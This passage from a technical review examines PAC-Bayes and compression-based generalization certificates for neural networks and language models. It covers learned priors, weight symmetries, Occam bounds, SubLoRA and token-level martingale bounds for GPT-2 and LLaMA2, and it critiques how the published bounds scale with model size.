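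*Results from Dziugaite and Roy. The certificates hold with probability at least 96.5%.*

These were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. The network needed 5,144 nats to learn real digits. In the control with random labels, the same architecture needed 39 times as many to memorize the labels, and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

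The certificates still loosen as the networks grow. With two hidden layers, quadrupling the width h multiplied the parameter count N by 7.3 and the KL by 1.5, so the KL grew roughly as h^0.28, or N^0.2. This is much slower than linear growth in N and lies between the last two rows of the table of scaling assumptions. If the trend held while the data grew in proportion to N, the KL per example would fall quickly and the bound would tighten. But the experiment kept the data fixed, so this is an extrapolation from small networks on an easy task.

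The certificates are also loose, at about five to six times the noisy network's test error. A held-out bound on the 10,000 test images is only about half a percentage point above that error.

### Training against the bound and learning the prior

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained the noisy network on the bound from the start and used all ten MNIST classes. Their best training objective comes from an approximation to the kl form that is tighter than McAllester's when the error is below 25%. With a prior centred on random initial weights, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units got a certificate of 31.6%. Its noisy test error was 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training. The KL term dominated training and kept the posterior too close to the prior to learn well. When they reduced the weight of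 that term for a convolutional network, the noisy test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%.

They then learned the prior from data by training an ordinary network on half of the training images and centring the prior on it. The posterior started there and was trained on all the images, but they computed the certificate using only the half not used for the prior. This is valid because the theorem requires only that the prior be independent of the examples in the bound. The fully connected network's certificate fell to 2.8%, with a noisy test error of 2.0%, and the convolutional network's fell to 1.6%, with a test error of 1.0%.

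Nearly all of this tightness comes from the held-out half. For both networks, the centre of the prior had the same test error as the final noisy network, to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The KL divided by n was 0.001 for the fully connected network and 0.0001 for the convolutional one, so the posterior had barely moved from the prior. If a fixed network had the convolutional network's training error of 1.27% on 30,000 unused images, a plain held-out bound, which needs no PAC-Bayes theorem, would be about 1.5% at a failure probability of 2.5%.

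In principle, the method has an advantage over held-out testing, because the posterior can also learn from the examples that certify it. On CIFAR-10 the posterior did improve on the prior, but lower test error came with looser certificates. With half the data used for the prior, the centre of a nine-layer network's prior had a test error of 25.2%. One objective lowered the noisy test error to 23.1% and gave a certificate of 37.3%. Another stayed closer to the prior, with a noisy test error of 24.5% and a certificate of 30.3%. A third, which gave the KL little weight, had a noisy test error of 22.0% and a certificate of 86.3%.

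The CIFAR-10 results do include certificates that improve with size.

| Network | Certified error | Noisy test error | Test error of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers, 6 million parameters | 25.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| 13 layers, 10 million | 18.3% | 15.7% | 15.9% |
| 15 layers, 13 million | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% |

*Results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with 70% of the data used for the prior.*

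As with a held-out bound, the certified error falls because the larger networks make fewer mistakes. The gap between the certified error and the test error goes from 3.7 points to 2.6 and then 3.4, with no clear trend. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that the KL tended to shrink in the deeper networks, and suggest that weight updates may be smaller in higher dimensions. That KL measures only how far the weights moved after the prior was trained, and most of the learning happened while training the prior.

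A follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), found consistently tight bounds across six datasets and concluded that the learned prior played a crucial role. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) set learned priors aside because, they argue, on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, but is more complicated.

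Their own certificates use priors that see no data. Writing K for the right-hand side of the kl form, they prove that r ≤ r̂ + K + √(2r̂K). In the example with 6,000 nats and a training error of 3%, this bound is 20.8%, compared with 25.4% from McAllester's form and 17.1% from solving the kl form numerically. The closed form is mainly useful as a training objective, since the final certificate can always use the numerical solution. García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to train on the kl form directly, and report the first non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds for neural networks, which makes sense only if bounds with learned priors are excluded. These methods get a better bound from the same KL, but don't change how the KL depends on size.

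### Removing redundant differences between weights

Part of the KL may be unrelated to what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the KL enormously because it changes the distance between weights. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the rescaling that makes the KL smallest. The search can use the training data because they prove the theorem for a smaller KL that ignores rescaling, and the KL after any rescaling is at least as large as that value.

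For MNIST networks of several widths and a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy, the search typically cut the KL by a factor of 4 and the bound by a factor of 2, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The search adds almost no assumptions, but a constant-factor improvement does not change how fast the bound grows with network size. Removing that dependence would require improvements that increase with width.

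Reordering hidden units also leaves the outputs unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy show that accounting for a finite set of such symmetries can lower the KL by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries. For 600 units, this limit is ln 600!, or about 3,200 nats, which is substantial compared with the KLs they measured. They found no tractable way to compute the reduction, so they instead centred the prior on the initial weights, since random initialization already breaks most of the symmetry.

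The general version of this idea puts the prior on behaviour, meaning the function from inputs to predictions, instead of on weights. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove that the ordinary KL splits exactly into two parts:

KL over weights = KL over behaviours + average KL among weights with the same behaviour.

Only the first part affects predictions. The second is zero if the posterior distributes probability among equivalent networks in the same proportions as the prior. In a highly redundant network the second part could be large, so the behavioural KL might grow much more slowly with N, or not at all. However, Rouchouse and colleagues describe this KL between distributions over functions as intractable in practice, and even their intermediate version, which removes only the redundancy from rescaling, has no closed form in general.

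### A Dirichlet-process bound that ignores the network

Vashishtha replaces the prior over weights with a prior over possible data sources. A Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random probability distributions, produces a random data source, and the training algorithm turns that source into a network. Updating the process with the training sample gives the posterior. Applying the same function to two random objects cannot increase the KL between their distributions (the data-processing inequality). The KL between the posterior and prior over networks is therefore at most the KL between the posterior and prior over data sources, where N does not appear.

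On MNIST, the reported certificates range from 16.1% for a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to 8.8% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million. The test errors were 7.7% and 0.8%, respectively. For all six networks, the certificate equals the training error plus the same 8.70 percentage points, because the penalty does not depend on the network.

The proof fails at the next step. To get a number, Vashishtha divides the input space into 256 cells and computes the KL between the prior and posterior probabilities of the cells. Grouping inputs into cells discards information, so this value, like the KL between networks, is at most the full KL between data sources. That does not show that the cell KL is at least as large as the KL between networks, which the guarantee requires. Using the full KL would be valid but useless. With a continuous base distribution it is infinite, because the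 posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples and the prior gives them none.

The cells do not depend on the labels, so shuffling all the MNIST labels would leave the penalty at 8.70 points. A network that memorized the shuffled labels would have almost no training error and a certified error of about 9%, but its true error would be about 90%. The bound is therefore invalid, and the stability from 7,850 to 4.2 million parameters is not evidence that a valid bound can be independent of size.

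The comparison with ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds is also misleading. Vashishtha's baseline gives an error bound of 358% for a fully connected network with 601,000 parameters, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified a bound of 31.6% on the same ten-class task, with a network of about 840,000 parameters and a prior chosen without any data.

### The noisy network and the deployed one

The standard PAC-Bayes certificate covers the randomized network, which draws new weights for every prediction. Developers normally deploy one fixed set of weights, and the theorem does not bound that network's error. Any single set of weights has zero probability under the posterior, so in principle it could perform badly without affecting the average. In experiments, the fixed network usually has the lower error. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with one layer of 600 units, the ordinary trained network had a test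 error of 1.8%, compared with 3.4% for the randomized one. For Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' fully connected network with a random prior, removing the noise and using the average weights lowered the test error from 9.2% to 5.6%. With learned priors on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal.

A developer could deploy the noisy network itself and accept its extra errors, or take a majority vote over many networks drawn from the posterior. The vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the sampled networks are wrong, so its expected error is at most twice that of the noisy network. The certified error bound therefore doubles, and the developer has to run many networks for each prediction.

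Derandomized bounds apply directly to a fixed network, but they contain extra terms. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) includes one that uses first and second derivatives to measure how smoothly the network behaves. In one set of runs with small networks, test error stayed flat as width grew, but this bound and an older margin bound both increased, the older one as width to the power 0.46 or 0.76. In another set, both bounds fell with width at a learning rate of 0.05, while at 0.01 the new bound rose slightly and the older one fell. Training settings can therefore change whether the same bound rises or falls with width.

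Noise is unnecessary when each weight can take only finitely many values, because a prior can then assign positive probability to the exact network a developer deploys, which makes the KL finite.

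## Bounds from compressing the trained weights

A computer stores a trained network as a string of bits. A code fixed before training assigns each network a prior probability, with shorter codes giving higher probabilities. The code length, which anyone can measure by compressing the network, then replaces the KL divergence in the bound. How the guarantee scales with N depends on how fast the shortest code people can find grows.

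### The Occam bound

Let c(h) be the length in bits of network h's codeword in a self-delimiting code, in which no network's codeword is the beginning of another's. Suppose the loss always lies in a range of width Δ, which is 1 for an error rate. The proof has four steps.

1. Toss a fair coin repeatedly and read the results as bits. They begin with the codeword for h with probability 2^(−c(h)). They cannot begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality.
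2. For any one network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²) that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by more than t.
3. Allow network h a failure probability of δ·2^(−c(h)), so that longer codes get smaller shares of δ. Setting the expression in step 2 equal to this share and solving for t gives the network's margin.
4. The probability that any network at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares (the union bound), and by Kraft's inequality that sum is at most δ.

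With probability at least 1 − δ, every network therefore satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((c(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If every codeword uses 32 bits per parameter, it reduces to the parameter-counting bound. It is tighter only when the trained network has a shorter codeword.

Anything that sender and receiver agree on before seeing the data adds no bits to the message, including the architecture, the decompression program and the random seed for the initial weights. Choices made afterwards must be encoded, so picking the best of eight learning rates adds 3 bits. An ordinary compressed file also needs a header giving its length, which takes about 40 bits for a file of a million bits.

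Suppose there are 10 million training documents, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.01. The penalty stays below 1 only if the code is shorter than about 29 million bits, or 3.6 MB. A model with a billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits, which gives a penalty of 11.8. To bring the penalty below 1, the code would have to average less than about 0.029 bits per parameter. Reducing the penalty to a useful 0.1 requires a code 100 times shorter than the 3.6 MB limit, about 36 kB, because the penalty grows as the square root of the code length.

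### From noise stability to random subspaces

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, began by adding noise at one layer of a VGG-19 image network trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled the noise to 10% of the size of that layer's input, and the noise's relative size shrank quickly in the layers above. Norm bounds assume that errors grow from layer to layer. If errors shrink instead, each layer can be replaced by a crude approximation without changing the network's output much.

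Their compression method draws k random matrices of +1s and −1s before seeing the data. For each matrix, it multiplies every entry by the corresponding weight in the layer and records the sum. The decoder rebuilds the layer by multiplying each matrix by its sum and averaging the results. The more stable the network is to noise, the smaller k can be.

Some later layers needed only about 1% of their original parameters, such as 22,735 instead of 2.36 million, but one early layer with 590,000 parameters needed 3.46 million. The seven layers that Arora and colleagues list have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total, before the constants and logarithmic factors they left out, compared with only 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The bound was vacuous, though many orders of magnitude smaller than the norm bounds they compared it with. For fully connected layers, the effective count still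 grows at least in proportion to the width.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard engineering tools to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They pruned a trained network by setting most of its weights to zero, then quantized the rest, storing each weight in fewer bits as an entry in a short list of shared values. The message contains the positions of the nonzero weights, the list, and each weight's place in it. Tolerance to weight noise lowers the KL, so they also subtracted some bits for it. The certificate therefore covers the noisy network.

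On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues kept 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters. The effective code length was 6.23 KiB and the certified error was 46%. For ImageNet, they compressed MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small, from 5.93 MiB to an effective 350 KiB. The certified error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 categories. The compressed network had a training error of 35%, so the square-root formula would have given a bound above 120%. The bound is non-vacuous only because they used a sharper inequality that behaves like the kl form. They could not get a non-vacuous bound for AlexNet, which has 61 million parameters.

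They also estimated how much compression a tight certificate would require. If a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 KiB, the kl form of the bound would certify an error of at most about 32%, close to the true 30%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible during training instead of afterwards. They wrote the N weights as

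θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a vector of only k numbers. Training adjusts w alone, so the network can move in just k random directions out of N. Both θ₀ and P come from a shared seed, so the message needs to contain only w. They rounded its entries to a few values, which they learned along with w, and used shorter codes for the more common values. For MNIST, k was 1,000 and there were seven values, so the whole message takes about 3,000 bits.

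| Network and data | Method | Code length | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Pruning and quantization | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Random subspace | 0.38 KB | 11.6% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | Pruning and quantization | 350 KiB | 96.5% |
| MobileViT, ImageNet | Random subspace | 46.3 KB | about 94% |

*Results from Zhou and colleagues (pruning) and Lotfi and colleagues (subspaces), at 95% confidence.*

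On ImageNet, the code became almost eight times shorter but the certified error barely changed. Solving the kl form for the training error, given these figures, implies that the compressed network got roughly three in four training images wrong. A shorter code reduces the penalty but usually raises the training error, and the best bound comes from balancing the two.

Code length depends on what a network has learned. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 parameters, but it lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images. With random labels, every bound was 100%, and a better code could not have lowered it. The 50,000 random labels, each one of ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all must encode that information, so its code almost certainly can't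 be much shorter. With 50,000 examples, a code of 166,000 bits gives a penalty of 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 48. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their total code length still rose slowly. The tightest bound came from a network with slightly more parameters than training images, although larger networks usually have lower test error. They suggested that a better, nonlinear way of compressing the parameters might reverse this trend.

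### The first bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended the method to language models trained from scratch. They used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens, and treated each document as one independent example. A document's loss is its average number of bits per token.

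To bound this loss, they mixed in some uniform guessing, as in the held-out bound for language models. With this prediction smoothing, a token to which the model gave probability p gets

(1 − α)p + α/V,

where V is the vocabulary size, about 50,000 for GPT-2. A larger α narrows the range of the loss and so reduces the penalty, but makes the predictions worse. With α = 0.1, the range is 18.8 bits and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss. With α = 0.001, the range is 25.6 bits and the added loss is negligible. Since α is just another number in the message, they could choose the best of eight values after training for 3 extra bits.

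Computing the training loss on the whole dataset would have taken three days on eight GPUs, so they estimated it from 10,000 random training documents in 45 minutes on one GPU. They added another Hoeffding margin for the sampling error. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that margin is about 0.3 bits.

Their compression method, SubLoRA, combines random subspaces with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They applied LoRA to the attention layers and the output layer, and left all other weights at their random initial values. They then restricted the entries of the thin matrices to a random subspace and quantized the result.

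| Version of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | Certified loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then quantization | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 |

*Bits per token, from Lotfi and colleagues.*

The certified loss for SubLoRA is only 1.6 bits above the compressed model's validation loss, but that validation loss is 6.2 bits above an ordinary model's. Most of the gap between the certified loss and the ordinary model's loss therefore comes from compression, not from the penalty. The ordinary model's loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step, and the compressed model's 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500. The guarantee is valid, but it covers a model too poor to deploy, which often produced ungrammatical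 text such as "The UK I The, are on the the under".

Lotfi and colleagues also certified larger versions of GPT-2, keeping the training set fixed.

| Parameters | Certified loss (bits per token) | Certified top-1 error | Certified top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.4% | 58.3% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 96.0% | 58.4% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.7% | 58.5% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.2% | 59.3% |
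| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.5% | 58.9% |

*Top-k error is the share of tokens that are not among the model's k most probable guesses.*

Lotfi and colleagues concluded that larger models get better guarantees, and to their knowledge no one had shown this before at practical sizes. The evidence is thin, however. All four larger models have a lower certified loss than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits, and among those four the loss does not fall steadily with size. The top-1 error shows no trend, and the top-100 error gets slightly worse as size increases. In a separate sweep over model sizes, the bounds on classification error were consistently tighter for smaller models. But they tuned the compression thoroughly only for the 124-million-parameter model, so the bounds for the larger models could probably be tighter.

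The setup also limited the code's length. For the larger models, w had either 25,000 or 50,000 entries with at most 17 possible values each, so its code could not exceed about 205,000 bits, or 26 kB, at any model size. The result shows that, with roughly the same small number of bits, a larger model can fit the training data about as well as a smaller one, or slightly better, even though the same number of random directions is a much smaller fraction of the larger model's parameters. It doesn't show that the models people use become easier to compress as they grow.

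### Why the code grows with the model

For an ordinary trained model, the code for the final weights grows roughly in proportion to N. The best quantization methods reach about 4 bits per parameter with little loss of accuracy, but rounding the weights further eventually changes the outputs. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples. It has learned almost nothing, so a short description must exist. But its weights are still close to their random initial values, and they are usually neither sparse nor low-rank. Quantization would use about as many bits for this model as for one trained on trillions of tokens.

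If the code length is proportional to N and the data stay fixed, the penalty grows as √N. If the number of documents also grows in proportion to N, the penalty stays constant but is too large for the bound to be useful. With 20 training tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per document, there are 50 parameters, or 200 bits of code, for each document, which makes the penalty 8.3 times the loss range at every scale. Counting tokens instead of documents as data makes the ratio of code length to data far smaller but requires a different proof. Codes that describe the training process can avoid the dependence on N.

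Part of the code, like part of the KL over weights, only distinguishes networks that behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input. If each of M equivalent implementations takes B bits to identify, their shared behavior takes only B − log₂ M bits. In a complete enumeration of tiny networks with nine weights, each −1, 0 or +1, and two levels of numerical precision, this pooling reduced the number of bits needed from 15.3 to 11.9. For full language models, they report non-vacuous bounds tighter than those from a lossless code for the same weights.

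The saving grows only with the logarithm of M. To bring 4 billion bits down to 29 million, a model would need about 2 to the power 3.97 billion equivalent versions. That many is conceivable, since every weight whose sign could flip independently of the others would double the number. Eamaz and Soltanalian find large families of weights that can change sign or become zero, in any combination, without changing any prediction on a stated set of inputs. Extending this to new inputs requires fresh test examples, which add their own margin. They also show that, in an ordinary dense network, checking each layer separately does not give a guarantee for the whole network, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

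Another way to avoid counting weights is to count the features a model uses internally. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 small and 13.6 for Gemma-2B, a much larger model, each with 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000 samples, only Gemma's bound was non-vacuous. These results can't isolate the effect of size, because the tests used dictionaries of different sizes (24,576 features for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma) and the models also differ in design and training data. The paper nevertheless presents Gemma's better results as a benefit of size.

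### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

A compression bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. This doesn't matter if compression leaves every prediction unchanged, but with SubLoRA the original network produces fluent text and the compressed one produces gibberish. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network, but those bounds were already vacuous.

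Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, took a more practical approach. Let f be the network of interest and h a simpler surrogate that has a good certificate of its own. Whenever f makes an error, either h makes an error too or the two disagree. Therefore

error of f ≤ error of h + rate at which f and h disagree.

A certificate for h bounds the first term. To bound the second, the developer runs both networks on fresh examples, counts how often they disagree, and applies the exact binomial bound from held-out testing. These examples do not need labels. The method works for any f, whatever its size or training, and N does not appear in the disagreement term.

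They certified a convolutional network on MNIST, and a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. For comparison, a recent norm-based bound gave an upper limit of about 4 × 10²¹ percent on the CIFAR-10 network's error.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Noisy network with a PAC-Bayes certificate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network with compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
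| *True test error of the target network* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

*Certified errors for the target network, from Bazinet and colleagues, with its test error for comparison.*

The best surrogate, which is also the simplest, is certified on the training examples outside its random subset, so its guarantee is an ordinary held-out bound. The compressed surrogate also relies on held-out data. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained it normally on half of the training set, then compressed only the change made by further training on the other half. That change took up about 0.03 KB and improved the network at most marginally.

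Two networks disagree at least as often as their error rates differ, so a surrogate that is much worse than the target cannot give a tight certificate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and the target 5.8%, so they must disagree on at least 9.2% of examples. The certificate adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so the certified error could not be below 24.2% even if both quantities were known exactly. If the roughly 9,000 examples used to measure disagreement had labels, testing the target on them directly would give a bound of about 6.5%.

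The method is therefore useful mainly when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. It loses this advantage in language-model pretraining, where the label is the next token and is already in the text.

Good surrogates may also be harder to find for larger networks. Bazinet and colleagues certified two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, which is about twice as large, even though GPT-2's own test loss was slightly lower. Both surrogates had codes of about 2 KB, but GPT-2's surrogate was much less accurate. This is weak evidence about scale because it comes from only two models, which also differ in design.

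One version of the method needs no certified surrogate. A developer who compresses a model to make it less expensive to run can measure how often it disagrees with the original, which bounds the increase in error rate. Bazinet and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of the same two language models could be guaranteed to disagree with the originals only about 2% of the time, even though both the originals and the 4-bit versions are far too large for a non-vacuous compression bound.

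## Language-model bounds when data grows with the model

A training set has roughly a thousand times as many tokens as documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens would have a penalty about √1,000, or 32, times smaller. But the Occam bound requires independent examples, and tokens are not independent. For example, "York" is far more likely after "New" than elsewhere. Strong dependence can greatly reduce the information in a sample. If every document consists of one random word repeated 1,000 times, a million tokens contain only 1,000 random draws.

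### Counting tokens with a martingale

A martingale is a running total whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are the standard example. The gambler may choose each stake after seeing earlier results, so the rounds need not be independent, but no round favours either side. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales with bounded steps, and gives the same limit on the probability of drifting far as Hoeffding's gives for a sum of independent terms with the same bounds.

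Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, constructed a martingale from text. They treated the training set as one long sequence of independently drawn documents separated by markers, and allowed the model's context to extend back only as far as the latest marker.

1. Fix a model before looking at the text. At each position, take its expected loss on the next token, given the tokens that actually came before, and subtract its loss on the token that came next. Given the context, this difference averages zero, so the running total of the differences is a martingale.
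2. Prediction smoothing keeps the loss at position i within a range of width Δᵢ. By Azuma's inequality, the average difference over D tokens exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2Dt²/Δ²), where Δ² is the average of the Δᵢ².
3. Give every possible model a share of δ that depends on its code length, and add up the shares, as in the Occam bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h with a code of c(h) bits then satisfies

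expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((c(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2D).

This is the Occam bound with D tokens in place of n documents. At 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the penalty is 0.26 times the loss range, compared with 8.3 times for the document version.

### What the token-level bound covers

The "expected loss" in this formula is the model's next-token loss, averaged over the contexts in the training text, if each next token were redrawn from the true distribution given its context. Because these contexts stay fixed, the theorem, unlike a document-level bound, doesn't bound the loss on new documents, which contain new contexts.

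Under this restriction, a model could satisfy the bound on the collection of repeated words and still fail on every word missing from the sample. Each document's first word determines the rest, so redrawing any later word changes nothing and the guarantee holds trivially for those words. The bound can count 1,000 tokens per document only because 999 of them carry no information about other documents.

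Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, to estimate how uncertain the next token is in real training contexts. The uncertainty was often high, especially at the start of a sentence. A model that had only memorized the token that followed each context would therefore do badly if that token were sampled again from the same context, so a low bound requires some generalization.

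They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using tokens redrawn by LLaMA2-7B. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other language tasks and a 99.1% correlation with their average perplexity, a measure of prediction error. This is weak evidence that the bound is informative about new text, because the comparison covers only four model sizes and almost any measure of quality improves with size over that range.

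### Bounds for models in practical use

Spreading the code over 9 billion tokens changes which kind of compression works best. The table compares certificates for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Data counted as | Certified loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | Documents | 12.12 |
| SubLoRA | Tokens | 10.49 |
| LoRA on all linear layers | Tokens | 7.85 |
| Monarch matrices | Tokens | 7.65 |
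| Ordinary training, then quantization | Tokens | 7.61 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 |

*The token-level results are from Lotfi and colleagues. A Monarch matrix is a structured product of two block-diagonal matrices, which needs fewer parameters than a full matrix.*

Bounds that count documents as data points were tightest for the most heavily compressed model, which wrote gibberish. When tokens are the data points instead, extra bits in the model loosen the bound so little that the best bound is for the ordinary pretrained model with quantized weights, which writes coherent sentences. Part of the improvement also comes from a small extra layer that uses the context to set the amount of smoothing for each token.

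A certified loss of 7.61 bits is still equivalent to choosing among about 195 equally likely tokens. To test whether this bound reflects more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues also certified Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best chain used one preceding token and had a certified loss of 10.5 bits. A chain using four had 22.4 bits because it had to store so many counts. GPT-2 had 7.9 bits when restricted to four preceding tokens and 7.6 with 1,024. Its certified loss is therefore much lower than that of a model that counts token pairs, but very little of the improvement comes from contexts longer than four tokens.

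The bounds for larger models are computed on Amber, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta has not disclosed what text it used to train LLaMA2, but the bound still holds because it covers every model the code can describe, however that model was trained.

| Model | Amber tokens per parameter | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 171 | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
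| LLaMA2-13B | 92 | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 17 | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

*Certified loss in bits per token, from Lotfi and colleagues' full results. Uniform guessing gives 14.97. A shorter table in the paper lists 6.39 for the 70B model at 2 bits, apparently the figure for its chat version.*

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models that people deploy. With the data held fixed, they get worse as the model grows, at every precision. The 70B model needs ten times as many bits as the 7B model, which makes its penalty about 3.2 times as large, and its lower training loss is not enough to offset this. The bound for GPT-2 also rises, from 7.61 bits at 124 million parameters to 8.50 at 355 million and 10.47 at 774 million. Across three models of antibody sequences, the certified loss rose from 1.62 to 2.41 bits between 94 and 377 million parameters, although the validation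 loss hardly changed.

### A penalty that depends on how much the loss varies

Azuma's inequality allows for losses that vary across their whole range, about 13 nats for a typical vocabulary. Real losses usually stay much closer to their expected values given the context. Freedman's inequality, another standard martingale result, uses the variance instead of the range, but nobody knows the true variance of text. Finzi and colleagues therefore derived a version that uses only observed losses.

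1. Before each token, guess its loss from the earlier tokens alone. Let Y be the guess, X the actual loss and μ the expected loss given the context. Smoothing ensures that X exceeds Y by less than some Δ, so A = (Y − X)/Δ stays above −1.
2. Pick a number s between 0 and 1. Start with a score of 1, and at each token multiply it by exp(s(μ − X)/Δ − v(sA)), where v(x) = x − ln(1 + x). This factor equals exp(u)·(1 + sA), where u = s(μ − Y)/Δ. Given the context, 1 + sA averages 1 − u, which is at most exp(−u), so the factor averages at most 1.
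3. The expected score after D tokens is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. Take logarithms and divide by D. Allow for the choice of s from a finite list K, and for the choice of the model through its code length, by dividing δ among them.

The result is

average of (μ − X) ≤ (Δ/s) · (C + average of v(sA)), where C = (c(h) ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)) / D.

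For small x, v(x) is close to x²/2, so the second term measures the squared error of the guesses. If the guesses were perfect, the penalty would be close to ΔC, whereas Azuma's inequality always gives a penalty of about Δ√(C/2). ΔC is smaller than Δ√(C/2) whenever C is below one half.

The inequality is closely related to existing ones, although the abstract calls it novel. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) had already built a score of this type from squared deviations around a guess made in advance, and *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) describes the family of inequalities to which it belongs. The squared terms in those scores are never smaller than v(sA), so the newer inequality sharpens a known method.

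### The terms of the bound

Applied to a quantized language model with a vocabulary of V tokens, the inequality gives a bound on the same redrawn-token loss:

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The training loss here is that of the original model, and the certificate covers the quantized model with smoothing.

The complexity per token, C, is the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With b bits per parameter, C is b · ln 2 · N/D plus a negligible amount for δ and K. Model size enters this expression only through N/D, which compute-optimal training holds constant.

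The C ln V term comes from the ΔC part of the inequality. If α is the share of uniform guessing in the predictions, no loss can exceed ln(V/α) = ln V + ln(1/α), and the ln V part of this limit gives C ln V.

The term √(2C) accounts for smoothing, which adds C ln(1/α) to the penalty and up to −ln(1 − α) to the training loss. With α = C/(1 + C), these additions always total less than √(2C).

S√C is the loss variation term. It is small when the actual losses stay close to the guesses made from their contexts.

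The quantization gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding the weights. Using fewer bits per parameter reduces C but widens this gap.

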